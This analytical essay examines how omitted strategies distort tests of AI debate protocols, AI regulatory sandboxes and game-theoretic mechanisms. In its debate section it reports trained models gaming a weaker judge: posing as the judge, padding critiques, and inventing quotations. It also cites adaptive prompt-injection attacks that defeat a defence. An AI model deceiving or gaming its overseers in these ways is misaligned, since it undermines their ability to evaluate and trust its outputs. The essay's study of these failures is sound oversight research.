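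Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping it check an argument. In their experiments, on programming problems and visual puzzles, the judge saw the problem and the proposed answer. One model defended its answer, and a critic could agree or disagree. Compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and nobody replies, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's view instead of checking it.

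With only five pairings, it is hard to separate this explanation from general ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later post about the project, says that the judge must be above a certain level of capability. The experiments also had no determined liar, since nobody had to defend an answer they thought was wrong.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did assign one side a false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

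| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly helped people, but 58% is only slightly better than a coin toss and far below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues aimed for on their physics puzzles. (The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.) Carro and colleagues had to instruct the debaters to stick to a consistent position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted into agreement. Models that need this instruction are unlikely to invent new ways of defending a falsehood.

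### Debaters trained to win

Training changes this, because it rewards a model for any tactic that sways the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution and got a reward if the judge approved it. In the other, it also learned to play Bob, who criticised the solution and got a higher reward when the judge rejected it. The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them in either version.

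Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, she was inserting remarks in which she posed as the judge or a critic in about 90% of cases. The judge's approval rose while Alice's accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the correct answers determined the reward. Her peak was only slightly higher with Bob than without him, but with Bob her accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on.

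This success depended on another rule, which the researchers added after seeing Bob exploit the judge's bias towards long texts. In early runs, his criticisms grew longer and longer, and he won on almost every problem. The researchers then penalised criticisms above a word limit, which they set at between 50 and 150 words. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Whoever runs the training also sets the format, so they can rule out this tactic within the mechanism itself. However, the limit may leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle error.

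Even with the limit, Bob learned to quibble about ambiguous wording. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the weaker judge.

Mathematics problems with a definite answer also make lies easy to catch. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive falsehoods may be much harder to detect on subjects where nobody can look up the answer.

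### Winning without finding the flaw

A different set of rules might deal with obfuscated arguments, which a word limit does not. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which Bob no longer has to point to a mistake. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a human can judge. Alice gains only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more the larger the error is.

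Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't do better than pick one at random. That claim is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she uses the same trick in the next round, the error falls to 0.01, and Bob has defeated her argument without finding the flaw.

But Bob can say the same about a sound argument. If all ten claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, he can still insist that exactly one is false. He then rejects the conclusion completely, although the probability he gives each claim is only 0.1 too low, and an honest Alice can't prove any larger error.

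The guarantee for honest provers therefore needs a condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with a probability of at most

ρ × ε

where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. The argument with ten essential claims has a ρ of 10. Now suppose that a conclusion depends on what most published studies found, and two-thirds of them support it. About a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support it, a single error is enough, and ρ is 50.

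Alice must also be able to answer all the smaller claims herself. If she knows only an unstable argument for a true conclusion, she loses. An honest Bob can still win, on average, against false arguments, stable or not. The protocol thus resolves the judge's dilemma cautiously, giving up some true answers to keep out false ones. This could be a serious loss in mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check such proofs instead.

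An earlier version of the paper's main theorem contained an error because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it. The theorem allows Bob more computation than Alice. The amount it allows grows more than eightfold with every claim she adds to a step, so each step has to be short.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives simpler rules that cover the same class of problems. Alice now says which of her smaller claims are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or choose one claim, partly at random, to pursue. In the example where two-thirds of the studies support the conclusion, he picks one of the supporting studies. If the conclusion is false, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a study that Alice has lied about.

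If the debate has three such levels, Bob catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1/64, so about 190 debates give him a 95% chance of catching one. If ρ were 50 instead of 4, he might catch a lie only once in 125,000 debates. Under the new rules, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, and the guarantee holds for each question rather than on average. Under the older rules, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which makes it harder to learn in training.

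These results are about idealised players. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator games on long texts, with rewards carefully matched to the theory. They studied how the models' incentives still became misaligned. The formal games also treat the debaters as strict opponents, so they leave out coordination between the two against the judge.

Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do substantially better on this class of problems if they use the human judge only as a source of yes-or-no answers, as all earlier theory had done. Under such rules, the number of answers needed to find a false claim grows at least in proportion to ρ raised to the power of the number of levels in the debate. A protocol that handles more delicate arguments would therefore have to use some further structure in human judgement, such as a known relationship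 between a judge's answers to different questions.

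## Regulatory sandboxes, where firms volunteer and can leave

Regulators who try out rules on real firms usually work with volunteers. They can hardly ask a company to break a rule to see whether anyone notices, whereas the designers of a debate can assign someone to defend a falsehood. In a regulatory sandbox, companies test a new product in real conditions under supervision before it goes on the market (Divissenko, *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2026). The regulator may also exempt them from some legal requirements during the trial (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The UK's financial regulator announced the first such scheme in 2015, and by 2021 there were 73 in 57 countries.

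If a trial goes smoothly, we learn that the firms that volunteered could follow the rules while the regulator was watching, but we learn much less about firms that stayed away.

### AI sandboxes in Europe and elsewhere

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one it shares with other states. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. According to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems, and the Spanish authority used the experience to publish guidelines that December.

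Participation is voluntary. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, any current or prospective provider of an AI system can join if it meets the selection criteria, and small firms normally pay nothing. CADE Project's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* describes the Commission's draft of the detailed rules, which would admit only systems that are not yet on the market or are undergoing significant changes.

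Each firm agrees on a plan with the authority. The amended law, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, protects firms from administrative fines for infringing the AI Act if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. They remain liable for damage they cause to others. The authority can suspend or end the trial if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce.

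Trials have a time limit, which the authority can extend, and the procedure for leaving must be simple. The authority gives each departing firm a report on the trial and, if the firm asks, written proof of what the firm did. Inspectors who later assess the product must take these documents "positively into account", though under the draft rules the documents don't declare that the product complies.

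A trial that protects participants from fines can't show whether fines deter anyone, though the protection makes sense if the aim is to get firms to talk openly about their problems. As with the simulated cartels, deterrence depends on the chance of a sanction and on what it costs the firm. In a sandbox, close supervision makes detection unusually likely, and a firm that makes an honest mistake while following guidance pays no fine. Neither the chance nor the cost of a sanction there is a good guide to what firms face when inspectors rarely visit.

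Other current schemes are less formal. Utah's Office of AI Policy lets companies test AI products under customised oversight while officials study what rules the state might need, as Banta (2026) reports in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*. In the UK, the medicines regulator (MHRA) ran the second phase of its AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI, from April 2025 to May 2026, according to *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (GMJ News, 2026). It announced another sandbox for digital mental health products in November, in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (MHRA, 2026).

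### Twenty volunteers out of a hundred

Suppose a rule will eventually apply to 100 firms. Twenty join a sandbox and all of them comply. Half of the other 80 would evade the rule, so when it applies to everyone, 60 firms comply. The sandbox's 100% compliance rate therefore overstates compliance under the full rule by 40 percentage points.

Choosing participants at random may fix this, depending on how closely the regulator watches them. The table assumes that the volunteers would comply with the rule even without close supervision, and that nobody can evade it when closely supervised.

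| Firms in the pilot | Compliance under close supervision | Compliance under ordinary supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 volunteers | 100% | 100% |
| 20 firms chosen at random | 100% | 60% on average |

The result stays at 100% if the regulator changes only the sample, because the firms that want to evade can't, or only the supervision, because the volunteers don't want to evade. A regulator who made only one change at a time might conclude that neither fault mattered, much as rotating inspectors looked useless in the example of the firm and its filter.

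If every volunteer complies, the overstatement is

(1 − s) × (1 − c)

where s is the share of firms that volunteer and c is the share of the others that comply. If 80 of the 100 firms had joined and half of the remaining 20 would evade, the overstatement would be only 10 points. A sandbox with a dozen AI systems in it probably covers a small share of the market, so almost everything depends on c, which the sandbox doesn't measure.

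Suppose 60 of 100 firms comply with a rule and 40 evade it. If 20 of the evaders move abroad, 60 of the remaining 80 firms comply, so the official compliance rate rises from 60% to 75% although no additional firm obeys the rule. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the firms that left still sell to the same customers.

Real volunteers needn't be the best-behaved firms, however. Allen (2025) points out in *Regulatory Sandboxes* that firms don't need a sandbox if they designed their products to comply with existing law. Firms that claim the law doesn't apply to them stay away too. What regulators learn is therefore "skewed from the start", but not always in the same direction. If the volunteers are mostly firms with legally awkward products, perhaps only 12 of the 20 comply, while 60 of the other 80 do so easily. The pilot then shows 60% compliance, compared with 72% under the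 full rule.

### What studies of the UK financial sandbox found

The best evidence on which firms join a sandbox and what happens to them comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It accepted 118 firms into its sandbox in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. It looked for firms that had a real innovation, offered some benefit to consumers and needed its help. Each firm got a case officer and tested its product in a limited market for six months.

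*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox. Their chance of raising money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 6.1%. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also reports higher survival rates and more patenting.

The FCA had picked these firms, so they might have done well anyway. Cornelli and colleagues therefore compared firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. They also compared participants with 158 start-ups that never joined, matched on characteristics such as age, industry and location. Both comparisons showed a gain of about 15%.

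That figure is less reliable than the agreement suggests. If firms raise money 50% more often and the typical amount stays the same, they should raise about 50% more in total, not 15%. The mismatch may come from the statistical method. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, so the researchers added 1 to every amount before taking its logarithm. With this method, the estimated percentage depends partly on the unit in which money is measured.

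Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a different conclusion about the same scheme. They paired each sandbox firm with a fast-growing start-up of the same age in the same industry. The sandbox firms had more employees than the matched start-ups, and some evidence suggested they were more likely to raise capital. But they did not improve significantly after entering, which suggests that the sandbox selected stronger firms more than it strengthened them. With only 38 pairs in the fundraising comparison, the study could easily have missed a modest gain.

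Hellmann and colleagues also found that after a firm joined the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry over the next two or three quarters. A sandbox may therefore change the market the regulator is trying to learn about.

Neither study measured whether firms obeyed the rules. A firm can survive and attract investors whether it complies with a requirement or finds a way around it. Cornelli and colleagues also thought it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability.

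The funding study's way of handling selection wouldn't solve the compliance problem either. Comparing early entrants with later ones makes the funding estimate more credible because it leaves out firms that never joined, but a regulator who wants to predict compliance needs to know about those firms. The matched comparison includes some of them, but two start-ups of the same age in the same industry may not be equally willing to hide a violation.

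Even following participants after they leave might not help. Allen describes research by Doug Sarro on cryptocurrency trading platforms in Canada, where regulators kept using their sandbox tools to oversee platforms long after the platforms had nominally left. Their later behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how they would act under the ordinary rules.

### Firms that choose their regulator

Firms can often pick the rules they face, like the simulated agents that could join a group without punishment. Marcelin warns that AI providers might deliberately choose the less strict of the EU's national sandboxes. The AI Act may make this more attractive, because it requires participation in one country's sandbox to have the same legal effects throughout the EU.

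Suppose two countries run sandboxes for hiring software, and only the first tests whether the software discriminates against older job applicants. Developers who expect to fail that test apply to the second country's sandbox. Both regulators can then report that every participant met their requirements, and the first may conclude that age discrimination is rare in such software.

The Commission has to adopt common rules that should narrow these differences, and the Digital Omnibus allows an EU-level sandbox for some AI systems. It is too early to tell whether firms will shop around, because as of August 2025 Spain's was the only AI sandbox operating in the EU.

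Experience in finance doesn't settle whether firms seek out lenient regulators. An international network of regulators invited firms to test products in several countries at once. Allen reports that 38 applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing, and there has been no second round. This suggests that trials under several regulators are hard to organise. Allen also notes that AI companies tell governments that regulation will drive entrepreneurs away. Such warnings are weak evidence, since a firm has good reason to make them whether or not it plans to move.

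The clearest evidence that people move in response to a rule still comes from the Danish tax scheme for highly paid foreigners. Moving a product trial may be much easier than moving a family, but it may be pointless if the firm still wants to sell in the stricter country.

### Learning from a trial and citing it as proof

Defenders can reply that sandboxes were not designed to predict compliance. Article 57 lists their aims as legal certainty, sharing good practice, innovation, evidence-based learning by regulators and faster access to the market. Under the recitals in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, sandboxes should also help authorities understand the opportunities and risks of AI.

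This reply seems mostly right, because some conclusions don't require a representative sample. A single willing firm can show that a requirement is technically possible, or that a legal definition makes no sense for a real product. If a cooperative start-up with a case officer needs six months to produce the required documents, other start-ups will probably struggle too.

The error comes when someone cites a smooth pilot as proof that a rule will work. There are several routes by which this could happen. National authorities must report every year on what their AI sandboxes have taught them, including, where relevant, possible revisions of the AI Act. Utah's officials are studying their trials to help lawmakers decide what to regulate. The public may also see a flattering selection of trials, since an exit report becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree. (The authorities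 do have to publish at least abstracts of their annual reports.)

Allen worries that a regulator becomes a "cheerleader" for the firms it chooses for its sandbox. The FCA's 2017 review of its own sandbox gives this worry some support. The FCA was satisfied with consumer protection partly because it had worked with firms to design safeguards for their tests. That work shows that safeguards existed during the tests, but not how well they protected anyone or whether other firms would adopt them.

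We lack direct evidence that sandboxes overstate compliance. We know of no study, in finance or AI, that measured compliance in a sandbox and again when the same rule applied to the whole industry. We also know of no evaluation of an AI sandbox from 2025 or 2026 that compares participants with firms outside it. The 40 points in the example are therefore an illustration, not an estimate. The real figure could be close to zero in an industry where most firms want to comply or inspectors can easily check every product.

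The AI Act's annual reports may not provide the missing information. The first report from a sandbox that opens at the new deadline isn't due until August 2028, and the reports must cover the sandbox's own results and incidents but don't have to cover the conduct of firms that never applied.

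## When a missing strategy inflates a result and when it does the opposite

Nobody seems to have compared a regulatory sandbox with the full rule, but researchers have tested some other mechanisms both with and without a particular move. The first seven rows of the table describe such comparisons. In the last five rows, the effect of the move is an inference or a guess.

| Mechanism | Missing move | Same test with and without it? | What the move changed | How directly we know |
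|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines among students in fixed groups (Nikiforakis) | Punishing back | Yes | Fines raised contributions by 4.8 units instead of 8.4 | Directly, from few groups |
| Fines over 30 periods (Engelmann and Nikiforakis) | Long feuds | Yes | Fines raised later earnings by 1.7 units instead of 5.0 | Directly, but chance could explain the gap |
| Fines among students in Valencia | Sending messages | Yes | Contributions rose by at least 40% | Directly |
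| Auctions between learning programs | Staying out | Yes | The lowest bids became more common | Directly, in a simulation |
| PIGuard, a prompt-injection defence (Nasr and colleagues) | Adapting to the defence | Yes | Attacks on Gemini succeeded 71% of the time instead of 0% | Directly |
| Debate about images | Waiting to choose a lie | Yes | The honest side won 60% of games instead of 85% | Directly, though the judge's task changed too |
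| Games between language models (Tewolde and colleagues) | Signing binding contracts | Yes | Agents got 80% of the gain from cooperation instead of 7% | Directly |
| Spectrum auctions | Threatening rivals through bids | No | Revenue fell by under 1%, or some firms paid 31% less | From comparing markets, or bidders |
| AI-designed taxes | Hiding income, emigrating | No | The best top rate might be 50% instead of 73% | From a formula with assumed responses |
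| Fines for AI firms (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | Cutting output of both goods | No | Firms could charge the monopoly price unnoticed | From the market's equations |
| Groups with and without punishment (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | Changing groups, which every run allowed | No | Unknown | From what the agents did and wrote |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Staying away | No | Unknown | No measurement |

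We can't rank the cases by size because their units differ. Comparison can be hard even within one study. Nasr and colleagues tested each of twelve defences in roughly the way its designers had, so they warn against comparing success rates across them.

The controlled comparisons come from settings where adding a move is easy, such as a student experiment or a computer program. The cases closest to public policy are all in the lower part of the table. Researchers usually add a move because they already suspect it matters, so we can't use the upper rows to estimate how often omissions inflate results in general. In two of the seven, the Valencia messages and the contracts, adding the move made the results better.

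### When extra moves can only hurt the designer

When a test has a single participant whose gain is always the designer's loss, leaving out one of that participant's strategies can make the result look better but never worse. An attack on a language model comes close to this, since the attacker succeeds exactly when the defence fails.

Let S be the set of moves the sandbox allows and T the larger set that exists in the world, which contains everything in S. Let u(s) be what the participant gains from move s, so that the designer's result is −u(s). Then

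max u(s) over T ≥ max u(s) over S

because the participant can still make whichever move was best in S. The designer's result in the full game is therefore no better than in the sandbox, and

overstatement = max u(s) over T − max u(s) over S ≥ 0

The right-hand side is also the participant's regret, so in this special case regret and overstatement are equal.

Whichever rules the designer picks, the larger set of moves leaves her no better off, so her best result in the full game can't be better than her best result in the sandbox.

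The proof assumes that the participant finds the best available move. A real attacker might not find it, as Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini defences showed, and a larger set of moves takes longer to search.

The proof also holds only for a single opponent, or several who act as one. The traveller's dilemma, one of the games that Tewolde and colleagues gave to language models, shows why. Two players each name a price, and each receives the lower of the two. If the prices differ, the player who named the higher one also gives $2 to the other. Suppose a company pays them. If they can only name $5, the company pays $10. If they can also name $4, each player does better by naming $4 whatever the other does, and the company pays $8. If $3 and then $2 are allowed too, the players keep undercutting each other until the company pays only $4.

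The company loses whatever the two players gain together, yet it benefits from their extra options because they use those options against each other. Similarly, a sandbox in which cartel members can't undercut one another would exaggerate how stable the cartel is.

### Moves that help everyone

In most mechanisms, participants can gain without the designer losing. The firm in the earlier example concealed its violation because concealment cost 2 and a filter cost 4. If a supplier starts selling filters for 1.5, the firm buys one. A sandbox that included concealment but left out the cheaper filter would predict no compliance when the true figure was 100%, understating compliance by 100 percentage points.

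In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, a binding contract can similarly raise each player's earnings from 1 to 2, although it leaves both players free to defect and brings in no outside money.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose all players prefer the same outcome to an equilibrium of a one-off game. Under suitable conditions, they can reach that outcome in equilibrium if they can sign contracts, use a mediator, meet repeatedly or see each other's records. The theorem doesn't show that players will find this equilibrium. For example, fuller records of partners' past behaviour should help in theory, but the language models did worse with them.

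If the designer wants the players to compete, however, leaving out contracts makes a test too optimistic instead.

### Talking about a shared resource

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested how much talk and fines help when people share a resource such as a fishery or a forest. Ostrom describes the game in her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*. In each round, eight people divide their tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource that pays less per token as the group puts more in. The group earns the most if it puts a total of 36 tokens into the shared resource, but selfish players would put in 8 each, for a total of 64.

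The resource's total return is a quadratic function of the number of tokens invested, X. From the two figures, we can therefore work out how much more the group earns than it would from the fixed return alone:

extra earnings = k × X × (72 − X)

where k is a constant. This comes to 1,296k at 36 tokens and 512k at 64, so the selfish equilibrium gives the group about 40% of the possible gain. Above 72 tokens, the group would do better to leave the resource alone.

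Ostrom, in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reports how much of the maximum the groups achieved when each player had 25 tokens per round:

| What players could do | Share of the maximum | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Only invest | −3% | −3% |
| Fine each other, for a fee | 39% | Gain wiped out |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 62% |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% | 69% |
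| Agree on their own investments and fines | 93% | 90% |

Players who had agreed on a plan broke it only 13% of the time, even though nobody enforced their promises. If people cared only about money, talking should have made no difference. Players couldn't see who had broken the plan, so they scolded the whole group, and most offenders went back to the agreed amount. With 10 tokens each instead of 25, groups that talked before every round achieved close to 100% of the maximum, up from 37%.

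Groups with fines kept 69% of the maximum after a single conversation. A sandbox with fines but no talk would have suggested that groups can't profitably govern themselves with fines. Much of the gain may have come from the conversation itself, since groups that talked before every round reached 62% without any fines.

Players got the new options only after ten rounds, so practice might explain part of the improvement. Ostrom notes that groups in the basic game started below the equilibrium and slowly moved up towards it. Practice could account for much of the 39%, which is about the equilibrium level, but less easily for 62% or 85%. The 93% is also flattering because it covers only the four groups that reached an agreement. The two that didn't averaged 56%, which brings the average for all six to about 81%. All six groups had experience of earlier versions.

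Villagers who depend on a shared resource behaved similarly. Ostrom describes an experiment by Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis in which people from five villages could talk, while people from five others faced a limit on use with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection per round. The villagers under the regulation took more than those who could talk. Nobody had both, so the experiment doesn't show how well the regulation would work among people who also talk, as villagers normally do.

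Bidders in a spectrum auction can also talk to each other and agree to bid less, at the seller's expense. Tests that leave out communication therefore tend to make an auction look better than it is and fishery management look worse than it is.

### An employer who knows only some of the worker's options

A designer may not know which moves are missing. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies an employer in this position, who can see what a worker produces but not what he does. She knows some actions open to him and suspects there are others, but has no idea how likely any of them are. She therefore judges each contract by the least it could earn her. The worker maximises his average pay minus the cost of his effort, and she can't pay him less than zero.

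Suppose the employer knows of one action, which produces 100 on average and costs the worker 25. In the restricted game, where this is his only action, she could offer him 25% of output. He would only break even, but Carroll assumes that an indifferent worker does what the employer prefers, so he takes the action and she keeps 75 on average. If she offers 50%, she keeps only 50.

Now suppose that the worker may have other actions. Write α for his share. The known action gives him 100α − 25 after costs, and extra options can't make him worse off, for the reason given in the proof above. Whatever he does, then,

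his pay ≥ his pay minus his costs ≥ 100α − 25

For every unit he receives, the employer keeps (1 − α)/α units. With a 25% share, for example, she keeps 3 for every 1 he gets. If 100α is at least 25, her earnings are therefore at least

(1 − α)/α × (100α − 25) = (1 − α)(100 − 25/α)

| Worker's share | Employer earns in the restricted game | Employer's guarantee | Largest possible overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
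| 25% | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| 30% | 70 | 11.7 | 58.3 |
| 40% | 60 | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 16.7 | 8.3 |

The 25% contract guarantees the employer nothing. If the worker discovers an action that takes no effort and produces 1, he earns 0.25 from it, which is better than breaking even, so he takes it and the employer gets 0.75. He would also take an effortless action that produced even less. Under the 50% contract, the known action leaves him with 25, so he would switch to an effortless action only if it produced more than 50, and the employer would get half of that.

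The guarantee can also be written as 125 − 100α − 25/α. Its slope is −100 + 25/α², which is zero at α = 0.5, so 50% is the best share. Carroll proves that no other contract offers a better guarantee. If the employer were certain that she knew every action, a more elaborate contract could beat a simple share, such as one that pays only when output hits the level that best distinguishes hard work from idleness.

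The guarantee shrinks if the worker can gain privately from an action the employer wouldn't want, perhaps by doing a second job in office hours. In Carroll's model, a private gain of up to 24 has the same effect as raising the cost of the known action from 25 to 49, so the best share rises to 70% and the guarantee falls to 9. If the private gain can reach 75, no contract guarantees the employer anything. Carroll therefore warns against using the model where a worker might be able to steal all the output.

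The guarantee is also only a minimum, since the worker may have no other actions. If the employer knew exactly what he could do, she could always write a contract that earned her more than 25. But she can't raise the guarantee by offering him a menu of contracts and inferring his options from his choice.

### Choosing the best of many mechanisms

An employer who tried all of these contracts in the restricted game would choose the 25% share, which has the highest score but no guarantee. It scores highest because it leaves the worker with nothing to lose by switching to another action, and the restricted game has no other action to switch to.

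The same thing can happen when a designer tests many mechanisms in one sandbox and keeps the best. Each sandbox score is the mechanism's true performance plus its overstatement, so the mechanism with the highest score tends to have a large overstatement, even if the sandbox is right on average. Suppose true performance and overstatement are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten mechanisms will then beat the average score by about 22 points, of which 11 are overstatement. The best of a hundred will beat it by about 35, of which 18 are overstatement.

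Under these assumptions the search is still worthwhile, because the winner is better than the average mechanism, though by only half as much as it seems. The result is worse if the mechanisms that score well are also most exposed to the missing moves, as in Carroll's example. A program that designs a mechanism inside a sandbox, such as the AI Economist's tax planner, repeats this kind of selection throughout its training.

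Repeating a test reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't correct for strategies the test leaves out. To choose their system of fines, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues screened a small set of candidates and rejected those that failed to reduce severe market division. They tried the best ones on a second family of models and also varied settings such as the size of the fines. They then fixed the final version and collected new runs for the published results.

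Testing the winning system in new runs is good practice, because a system that had won by chance would probably have done worse in them. But the new runs used the same market and the same measure of collusion, so a system that pushed firms into cutting the output of both goods could have passed the final test as easily as the screening.

### Which omissions matter

Every test leaves something out, so an omission alone is no reason to reject a result. The employer in Carroll's model can't list everything the worker might do, but she can still guarantee herself 25. She only needs to know what the worker can already earn and how his pay relates to her profit.

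Many omissions are harmless. For a single participant who cares only about payoffs, a missing move matters only if it has a higher payoff than every move in the test. For example, if the test already lets a firm conceal at a cost of 2, the regulator can safely leave out a bribe that costs the firm 6.

This rule is less reliable when several people interact. Students who retaliated against fines lost money by doing so, but the possibility of retaliation still weakened the fines. In the shared-resource game, giving each player 25 tokens instead of 10 added only moves that no one would make in equilibrium, where players put in at most 8. Yet groups with 25 tokens per player achieved −3% of the maximum, compared with 37% for groups with 10. Some players followed simple rules, such as putting in more whenever the last round had paid well, and with more tokens they could overshoot further.

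A missing strategy can inflate a result only if it also affects what the designer cares about. Exit did not affect the regulator's goal in the river example, because the regulator only wanted a clean river.

When testers compare two mechanisms, an omission matters only if it affects them differently. That is why a fixed attack could give almost the right figure for how much PIGuard helped Gemini. In Carroll's example, the missing actions could cost the employer 75 under one contract and 25 under the other, which is enough to reverse their ranking.

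A tester comparing two mechanisms should therefore worry most about moves that one makes more tempting than the other. Emigration may be such a move in the AI Economist, where the planner's taxes gave the most skilled worker more reason to leave than the rival schedules did.

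## How testers can look for the strategies they left out

Testers can't check for a strategy, such as emigration, until they think of it. If a computer can simulate many more strategies than the test includes, a procedure called double oracle can find some of the missing ones. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure for two players. It starts with a few strategies for each player and finds an equilibrium of that restricted game. For each player, it then searches all the strategies the simulator allows for the best response to the other player's equilibrium strategy. If a new strategy does better, the procedure adds it and solves the game again. It stops when neither player can gain from a new strategy.

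### Two rounds of the search

Suppose a firm wants to avoid as much tax as it can, and an inspector who wants to prevent this has time for one kind of check per year. The table shows how much tax the firm avoids.

| | False invoices | Hidden bank account | Cash sales | Moving abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check invoices | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Check bank records | 6 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Visit the premises | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

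The first test includes only false invoices, hidden accounts and the two checks aimed at them. In equilibrium, each side uses each of its two options half the time, and the firm avoids 3 on average.

In round one, the search finds that the firm could avoid 5 against this inspector by making cash sales, so it adds cash sales. It doesn't add visits, because the firm as it now behaves would avoid 4 if the inspector visited, which is worse for the inspector than 3. In the new equilibrium, the firm makes only cash sales and avoids 5.

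In round two, the search finds that a visit would cut this to 1, so it adds visits. The inspector now checks invoices 30% of the time, checks bank records 30% of the time and visits 40% of the time. The firm uses false invoices 40% of the time, hidden accounts 40% and cash sales 20%, and avoids 3.4. Moving abroad would avoid only 3, so the search ends without adding it.

A tester who stopped after round one would have put the loss at 5, which is too high, because the firm had a new way to cheat and the inspector could not yet respond. Restoring only the participants' missing moves can therefore make a mechanism look worse than it is.

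Lanctot and colleagues measure the distance from equilibrium by adding up how much each player could still gain by switching to a best response:

NashConv = Σᵢ [ max uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ]

The formula adds up the players' regrets, where σ is what the players do now and the maximum covers every strategy s open to player i. In the example, the sum starts at 2 because the firm could avoid 5 instead of 3. It rises to 4 after round one, when the inspector could cut the loss from 5 to 1, and falls to 0 after round two.

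With two players and a finite list of strategies, the search always reaches an equilibrium, but it may have to add every strategy first, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium uses all three moves.

Like the equilibrium condition, the search changes one player's strategy at a time, so it can miss collusion. A tester could look for collusion between two bidders by treating them as a single player who collects both their profits. But with ten bidders there are 45 pairs to check, and larger cartels are possible too.

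### When there are too many strategies to list

Most interesting games have far too many strategies to put in a table, so Lanctot and colleagues proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO), in which each strategy is a neural network that chooses an action in every situation. A new network learns by trial and error to beat a mixture of the opponents' existing networks. The program then plays the networks against each other to estimate their payoffs and works out how often to use each one in the mixture. It trains the next network against that mixture.

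The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of players. If each player has ten networks, there are 1,000 combinations with three players and 100,000 with five. Lanctot and colleagues mostly tested a faster approximation, which trains a fixed number of networks in parallel.

In one experiment, pairs of programs learned to play laser tag. After ordinary training, programs scored 34% less on a small map and 72% less on the largest map when their partner came from a separate, identical training run instead of their own. The faster version of PSRO cut these losses to 5.5% and 15%. A test that pairs programs only with their training partners can therefore greatly overstate how well they play with others.

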